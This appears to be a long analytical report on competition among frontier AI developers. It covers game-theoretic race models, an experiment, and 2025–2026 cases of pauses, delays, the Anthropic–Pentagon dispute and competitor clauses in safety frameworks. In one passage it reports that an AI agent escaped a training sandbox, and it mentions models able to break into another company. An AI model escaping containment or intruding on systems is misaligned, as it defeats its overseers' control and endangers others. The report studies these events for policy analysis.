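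The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if it had chosen Safe, enough to turn an even chance into about 70%. But this figure comes from an exploratory analysis. The planned analysis, which adjusted for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, found a smaller effect. For players who had last chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds by 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, compared with 1.9 in the exploratory analysis. The planned analysis may understate the effect, because players who keep answering Unsafe with Unsafe also raise their pair's general tendency, which the analysis adjusts for.

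The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only one of the four versions of the exploratory analysis that included a player's position in the race found that lagging players chose Unsafe significantly more often, at the 5% level. In that version, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

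Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players using four strategies. One always chose Safe and one always chose Unsafe. The other two copied the opponent's last move, but one opened with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players tended to imitate whichever strategy earned more. When imitation was strong, "always Unsafe" did best at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that opened with Unsafe did best at 60%, and the copier that opened with Safe did best at 90%. The simulation matched the real participants better when imitation was weaker and behaviour more random, which left the strategies more evenly mixed.

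All the pairs in the experiment competed for the same prize under the same rules for making progress. Without a comparison group that had no rival, the results can't show that competition itself made people less careful. Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin careful companies along with careless ones.

### Whether a shared disaster holds anyone back

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies would not slow down even if the shared disaster were very bad. Suppose that a disaster becomes 10% likely as soon as either of two companies, A and B, deploys a certain system, and that B is about to deploy. A faces the 10% risk whether it waits or not, but if it waits it also loses the prize. Because the risk is the same either way, A would make the same choice if the disaster were ten times worse. B can reason the same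 way about A.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good.

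Until then, a firm with capability x whose rival has capability y earns profits at the rate exp(αx − βy). A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. There is no winner-take-all prize, and a firm that falls behind can catch up.

If both firms pace themselves, rising with the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a disaster may end them. If disasters strike at a constant rate λ, each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth more than racing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

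Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and a danger equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.345. But the firms will not necessarily pace just because both would prefer it. The outcome depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | General condition | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
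| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in an assurance game. If a leader at the threshold expects its rival to stop racing once they are level, it will slow down and let the rival catch up, and both will then keep to the threshold. If it expects the rival to race forever, it will race too, because racing would earn it 0.345 and slowing down until the rival catches up would earn it 0.340. When the hazard is above 1, even a leader whose rival never slows down gains from a short spell at the threshold, so permanent racing by both firms isn't stable.

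Pacing can last without a government to enforce it because each firm expects that if it speeds up, the other will race. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader may prefer to race forever, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to disaster.

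The two papers disagree mainly about what one company can achieve by holding back. In *Strategic Preemption*, a rival's deployment exposes both companies to the disaster even if one holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more capable company alone determines the risk, so a leader can reduce it by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. That assumption is more plausible when one company is clearly ahead than when several are level. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies care only about their own lost profits. Companies that cared about harm to others would find it easier to pace themselves.

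### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a commercial prize speeds up a race whose risks everyone shares. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed to the danger at that level for longer.

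The starting numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs race at full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The labs also compete for a prize, and a one-year head start gives a lab 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning it.

Two forces make the labs go faster than they would jointly choose. First, each lab improves its odds of winning the prize by speeding up, although some lab will win it however fast they go. Second, each lab counts only a third of the risk its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Gan removes each force separately and compares the results with a common rule that sets the research share that maximises the labs' total payoff.

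| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete, but each counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 63 of those points (91% of the reduction) if done first, but only 39% of the reduction if the labs already count all the risk they add. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the risk responds more strongly to every reason for speed, including the prize. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

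Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of these, the uncounted risk for 0.5, and the prize for 7.5.

The large figure for the prize partly reflects how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set how strongly the prize rewards speed to match. The result shows that impatience and shared risk can't explain such a fast race by themselves, but it doesn't show that real labs would race this fast. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If that chance is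 below about 11.8%, no contest over speed can produce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the general risk at 5% to 10%, but he argues that it should be higher during a full-speed takeoff.

One lab's restraint does far less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Requiring more safety research also has a limited effect if labs can still choose their speed. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they raise capability research to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement six companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race, because it covers safety controls and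 audits but not speed.

### Many small developers or a few large ones

In most of these models, more competitors mean more risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know one another's capabilities, with full enmity and µ = 1, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Two labs would use 11% of their computing power for capability research, while four would use 95%, the most the model allows.

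In Gan's model, every additional lab has its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to get there first but has less left for safety. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

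Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are fewer than a critical number of firms, each can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a firm that drops out doesn't stop the others. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in one industry and increase it in another. The researchers conclude that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and cautious entry by a public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances.

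Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging teams to merge, but in their model, adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut their precautions in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Gan's result depends on a different assumption, that the industry's total risk at a given pace stays constant as labs join. He assumes this to isolate the effect of competition. If each lab instead adds its own risk, labs may slow down when a new rival joins, but total risk still rises with each additional lab in the cases he calculates, which go up to five labs.

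### Whether it helps to know how rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the full-information case used so far, all teams know one another's capabilities. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. They think this third case is close to the real position of AI researchers, who know their resources but not how hard AI will be to build.

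A team that knows nothing about capabilities weighs two small effects. If it lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se. But it wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε. The effects balance when s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, which means that weaker teams take fewer precautions. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

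| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. The detailed results support the narrower claim that teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, even its own. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for all teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own, as in the table's lower row.

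Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. In an extension of their model, a firm's new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the threshold can build a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but can't undo the lead.

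Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with the earlier values of α, β, r and g and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is possible if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The limit falls to about 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6, because a firm has less to fear from racing and even a short head start can tempt it. Pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, but possible at any lag if it is above 1. Visibility therefore makes the most difference when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research.

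These results conflict less than they appear to. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams make one choice and can't react afterwards. Knowing the capabilities only tells them how close the race is, and a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond at any time, so they use the information to check whether the other is still holding back. Learning how capable a rival is may therefore increase the risk, while learning how it is behaving may reduce it. A disclosure about a relaxed restriction would mostly provide information about behavior. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because an evaluator who reports that a company has not sped up may also reveal how far ahead it is.

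Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No lab can then get ahead, so speed doesn't help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward together, and Gan finds that they slow to the pace of the common rule. This result depends on complete and immediate publication, since a lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. Publication also gives the capability itself to rivals, including foreign ones, whereas an evaluator's report can tell them about a company's progress without helping them catch up.

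Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see their opponent's last move, earnings, setback risk and progress, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved with less information. Its exploratory results suggest that seeing an opponent's move can encourage either unsafe or safe play. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after seeing an opponent do so, and more likely to switch to Safe after seeing an opponent choose Safe.

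## Cases in which a restriction carried a competitive cost

In an experiment, researchers can record every move a player's rival makes. With real developers, outsiders usually see one company's announcement, sometimes a reason for it, and another company's announcement from around the same time. Some claims that competition moved a safety decision therefore have much better support than others. They fall into four grades:

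| Grade | Evidence that competition moved the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The company says so | It may want an excuse, sympathy or a change in the law |
| Documented | Internal documents or testimony show it | Lawsuits and leaks bring out only some of the documents |
| Alleged | Current or former insiders say so | They may have seen only part of the decision, or hold a grudge |
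| Inferred | Only the timing suggests it | Both companies may have had the same reason |

New York's governor cited competition from New Jersey as his reason for approving General Electric's charter, which is "stated" evidence of competitive influence. When two developers loosen a filter in the same month, the evidence is only "inferred".

An internal memo from before a decision became controversial may be better evidence than the company's public statements. A company's claim that caution cost it business is less believable than an admission that it weakened a safeguard because of a rival, since the claim earns sympathy and the admission invites criticism. Even then, the company may be blaming the rival for something it wanted to do anyway.

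The grades measure evidence of influence, which is separate from cost. A developer can lose a large contract because of a restriction without changing anything it does. It can also drop a restriction because it fears a loss that would never have happened.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a developer losing business over a restriction. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful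 uses". Anthropic also claims in the petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

The Pentagon rejected those two limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

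Rivals were willing to take the business. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the night of 27 February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI claimed it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

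OpenAI's stated limits covered the same two harms as Anthropic's but were probably weaker. The contract wording that OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It ruled out using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could narrow that limit by changing its own policy, but this would not have affected Anthropic's refusal. After public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. Altman said he had been trying to calm the dispute but admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic. The evidence that OpenAI accepted looser terms to win Anthropic's business is therefore "inferred".

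Anthropic had little revenue directly at stake. It told investors that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, compared with the 8% that Developer A lost in the earlier example. But the designation also affects companies that use Claude in defence work, and Anthropic warned that it might suffer "material revenue losses". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list every possible loss, so these warnings don't show that any customer left.

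Some consumers moved towards Anthropic in the days after the February announcement, when Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. That fits the case in which cautious buyers reward a developer for keeping its restriction, though a burst of free downloads is weak evidence of lasting revenue. Investors were still willing to invest. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

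The designation also adds a penalty that was missing from the example of A and B, where a developer that kept its restriction lost only the customers who chose to leave. Suppose that a powerful customer can take another 5 from such a developer, but does so only if the other developer has relaxed, because otherwise it would have no other supplier. When h (the cost of relaxing) was 15, A kept its restriction after B relaxed, because that earned it 92 instead of 90. With the penalty, keeping the restriction earns A only 87, so it relaxes too. Both developers end up with 90, and the harm to outsiders doubles from 20 to 40. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma for every h from 5 to 18, instead of from 5 to 13.

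Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes to make it. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one of them. That statute requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the judge found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not meet that requirement. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

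On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling left a contractor to choose between meeting the secretary's demands and being called a national security threat.

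Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government needed to win in only one of the two courts to keep contractors at risk. If the ruling stands, other developers that train a refusal into their models and openly say so will also give the Pentagon a legal ground for excluding them. They can't easily avoid this by keeping the restriction in the contract alone, because many restrictions depend on training to work.

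Anthropic kept its two limits, so competition did not change that decision. It gave up other restrictions during the negotiations, and says it did so because the Pentagon demanded it. The Pentagon could presumably press harder because other suppliers were available, but the evidence that a rival influenced those concessions is again only "inferred".

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous capabilities, compared with months previously. Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough as the company came under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, said that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into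 the work.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. This could explain some of the change. An automated test that takes a day protects people as well as a manual test that takes a month if both find the same dangers. But automation works best for dangers that testers already know how to look for, and the GPT-4 tester described discoveries that took time. OpenAI might also have automated its tests even without rivals, because automation is cheaper.

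The evidence that competition shortened the tests counts as "alleged". Eight people making the same claim are less likely than one to be mistaken or resentful, but they may have heard the explanation from one another.

There is better evidence that a competitor moved OpenAI's release dates. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This "stated" evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI shortened its tests, since a company can also start testing earlier or assign more people. But it makes the insiders' explanation more likely, because testing is one of the last things a developer does before a release.

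On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its major models. The company said GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate report because it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its equivalent document only weeks later, but nothing beyond this timing suggests that OpenAI was following Google's example. The missing report also doesn't show that OpenAI skipped testing. If OpenAI tested the model properly, withholding the report prevented outsiders from checking its work but did not make the model more dangerous.

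That week, OpenAI also said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) connects this policy with accusations that the company was lowering its standards to release faster and publishing safety reports late. It adds that 12 former employees had just filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which they argued that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut even more corners on safety. The brief is insider testimony about OpenAI's incentives, but its claim about restructuring is a prediction, so it can't show why OpenAI shortened any particular test.

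### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards set out there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's pause had begun before the report came out, so it was not a response to it. But OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold afterward, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

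Competition for staff may have made OpenAI more cautious. The company had recently lost several senior people, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, OpenAI was under the pressure that Amodei describes in his account of the race to the top, in this case because it was trying to keep staff. But Freedman is an outsider, and the July break-in at Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason to pause.

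OpenAI said that its new security standards came at "great cost". In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), outside experts estimated that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a cost of the accident, which OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had no rivals. The estimate doesn't cover the competitive cost of the pause, which would be any customers, staff or time that OpenAI lost to other developers.

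*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (an isolated environment). OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complained that it increasingly had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. This is "stated" evidence that competition made restraint more of a disadvantage. OpenAI gave no figure, and it was arguing for common standards that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage.

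It is still plausible that OpenAI lost business by pausing. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Some customers may have chosen Claude because of these releases, but they might have done so even if OpenAI had kept training. The order of events alone therefore can't show how much business OpenAI lost because of the pause.

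OpenAI also had more demand than it could serve. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that shortly before the pause, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company already turning customers away may lose few immediate sales by slowing its research, and pausing training could even free some chips for customers. The competitive harm would come later, if OpenAI's next model arrived late and fell behind.

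Siddiqui also reports that Altman had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, which suggests he saw the problem partly as an assurance game. OpenAI then paused without such an agreement, after the sandbox escape made continuing more dangerous (a higher h in the example).

Anthropic has described a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had finished training a Mythos-class model in February but did not release it to the public until June, according to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. During those four months, Anthropic completed safeguards against misuse, and only a few partners could use the model, to strengthen their cyber defences. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports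 that Anthropic had also turned away Chinese-controlled firms.

Amodei gave these examples to defend himself against Nathan Calvin, a critic who follows the company's safety policy. Calvin had listed nine actions that he thought showed Anthropic simply wanted to win the race, including vast purchases of computing power and quiet changes to its safety commitments. Amodei answered with nine decisions that had cost the company money or delayed its work. Readers can check the release dates, but the size of the lost lead is Amodei's own estimate, and he had an obvious interest in making it sound large.

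On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). The National quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

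Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of it, and in a winner-take-all race that could lose a lab the whole prize. The loss is smaller in Gan's model, where a one-year head start gives a lab 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning. If that advantage compounds evenly over the year, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance against one equal rival from 50% to about 47%, and a four-month delay lowers it to about 42%.

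No loss from the November delay could have been visible when Amodei announced it, because Anthropic was still selling the models it had released three weeks earlier. Customers would notice a gap only when the next model failed to appear on time. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the stock at the close because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The shares had been up about 7% that morning, so this buying may account for much of the remaining gain. The rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, though it suggests the delay did not alarm them.

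The same post raises a more basic doubt about whether Anthropic moved the date at all. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so the only evidence of a change is in Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed a training run by more than a month to protect the model from theft. The blog's author accepts that some delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

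Anthropic had already decided to delay when it filed the prospectus on 26 October, so the decision can't have been caused by OpenAI's call for common limits, which OpenAI published later, on the same day as Amodei's essay. OpenAI's September pause might have caused it, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

### When developers did not follow

Twice in 2026, a developer kept to a stricter policy after a rival had chosen a looser one. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms although xAI had accepted them, and it kept refusing after OpenAI signed. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August after Anthropic had said it did not need to pause its own work. A company therefore doesn't always follow a less strict rival, even when both are preparing to sell shares and have strong reasons to show investors growth.

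In both cases, though, the developer probably had less to lose by holding back, or more to lose by relaxing a restriction, than it seemed. Government agencies supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and giving in would have damaged a reputation that helps it recruit. OpenAI had just learned that its models could break into another company, and its safety staff were leaving. Both companies were in the position of developer A when h is above 13 and it no longer gains by following a rival. Neither case tests what a developer does when a restriction threatens a large share of its sales. It would be a much harder test if a rival won over Anthropic's coding customers by allowing something that Claude refused.

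Public cases also probably give too favourable a picture. Companies have good reasons to announce a pause in training and stress the competitive disadvantage, but to say nothing when they shorten a test because of a rival. The public learns of a test shortened for that reason only if insiders talk, as they did in 2025. The lack of a "stated" case in which competition shortened a test is therefore weak evidence that this seldom happens.

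A developer can also resist pressure on one restriction and yield to it on another. Anthropic had promised in its safety framework to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that promise in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's demand.

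## Rules that let a developer relax when its rivals do

Anthropic cited its competitors' conduct as the reason for removing its promise to pause. OpenAI had added a related provision to its own safety framework ten months earlier. Both companies now have a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard or a pause depend on what rivals do. A company with such a clause discloses in advance that competition may influence its safety decisions, which outsiders usually have to guess. How much protection remains depends on the conditions the company attaches to the clause.

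### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a field such as biology or cybersecurity if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals' releases. A rival's unreleased model could also trigger the clause, though OpenAI would rarely know enough about such a model to act.

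Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The clause does cover critical-risk models, but a rival's release is not enough by itself. The rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must meet four conditions it set for itself.

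OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this, so a rumour should not be enough. OpenAI can test what a rival's released model refuses, but refusals are only one kind of safeguard. If the model answered a dangerous question and the rival suspended the account minutes later, the rival would look careless in such a test. It may also be unclear whether the rival's model has reached High capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity sounds vague.

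OpenAI must also judge that relaxing would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The company counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a change that made smaller disasters more likely could pass. And because the rule concerns overall risk, the more reckless a rival is, the easier it is to call OpenAI's own relaxation insignificant. Suppose a rival has brought the yearly chance of severe harm to 2%, and OpenAI's model adds 0.1 percentage points with its present safeguards but would add 0.5 with weaker ones. OpenAI's contribution would grow fivefold, but the overall risk would rise only from 2.1% to 2.5%, or by about a fifth. If the rival had brought the chance to 20%, the same change would raise the overall risk from 20.1% to 20.5%, or by about 2%.

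The company must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

These conditions are stricter than many voluntary promises, but OpenAI can avoid them. When its internal advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence about how those companies protect them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's own look sufficient in an ordinary review, with no formal adjustment, so the four conditions would not apply. The framework does not explain how much weight the group gives to this baseline.

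OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. The April 2025 update removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but thought that this did not excuse OpenAI. The four conditions did not apply, because OpenAI was changing the framework's scope, not responding to a named rival.

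OpenAI announced a larger rewrite of the framework in August 2026, saying that the existing version, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin reported. The new version does not appear to have come out by the end of November. On 1 September, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical under the existing framework, although it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, which include safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). The 2025 clause therefore probably still stands. A safety case could make the clause less important, if OpenAI has to show that its own model is safe whatever others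 do, or it could include what a rival does as part of the evidence.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic loosened details of its framework several times before 2026, but mostly for technical reasons. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that its models did not yet warrant that protection. Throughout, it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

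Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment for a different reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on many developers and one company's restraint may not reduce it. Anthropic writes that the earlier policy had promised to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The old promise was less firm than that suggests, because a footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 went further and removed the rule to which that footnote was an exception.

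Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers be able to make a strong case that even the best-equipped states could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research projects and closer monitoring of its internal work, but Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommended standard if other developers don't.

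An appendix sets out when Anthropic will go further. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it covers three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
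| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
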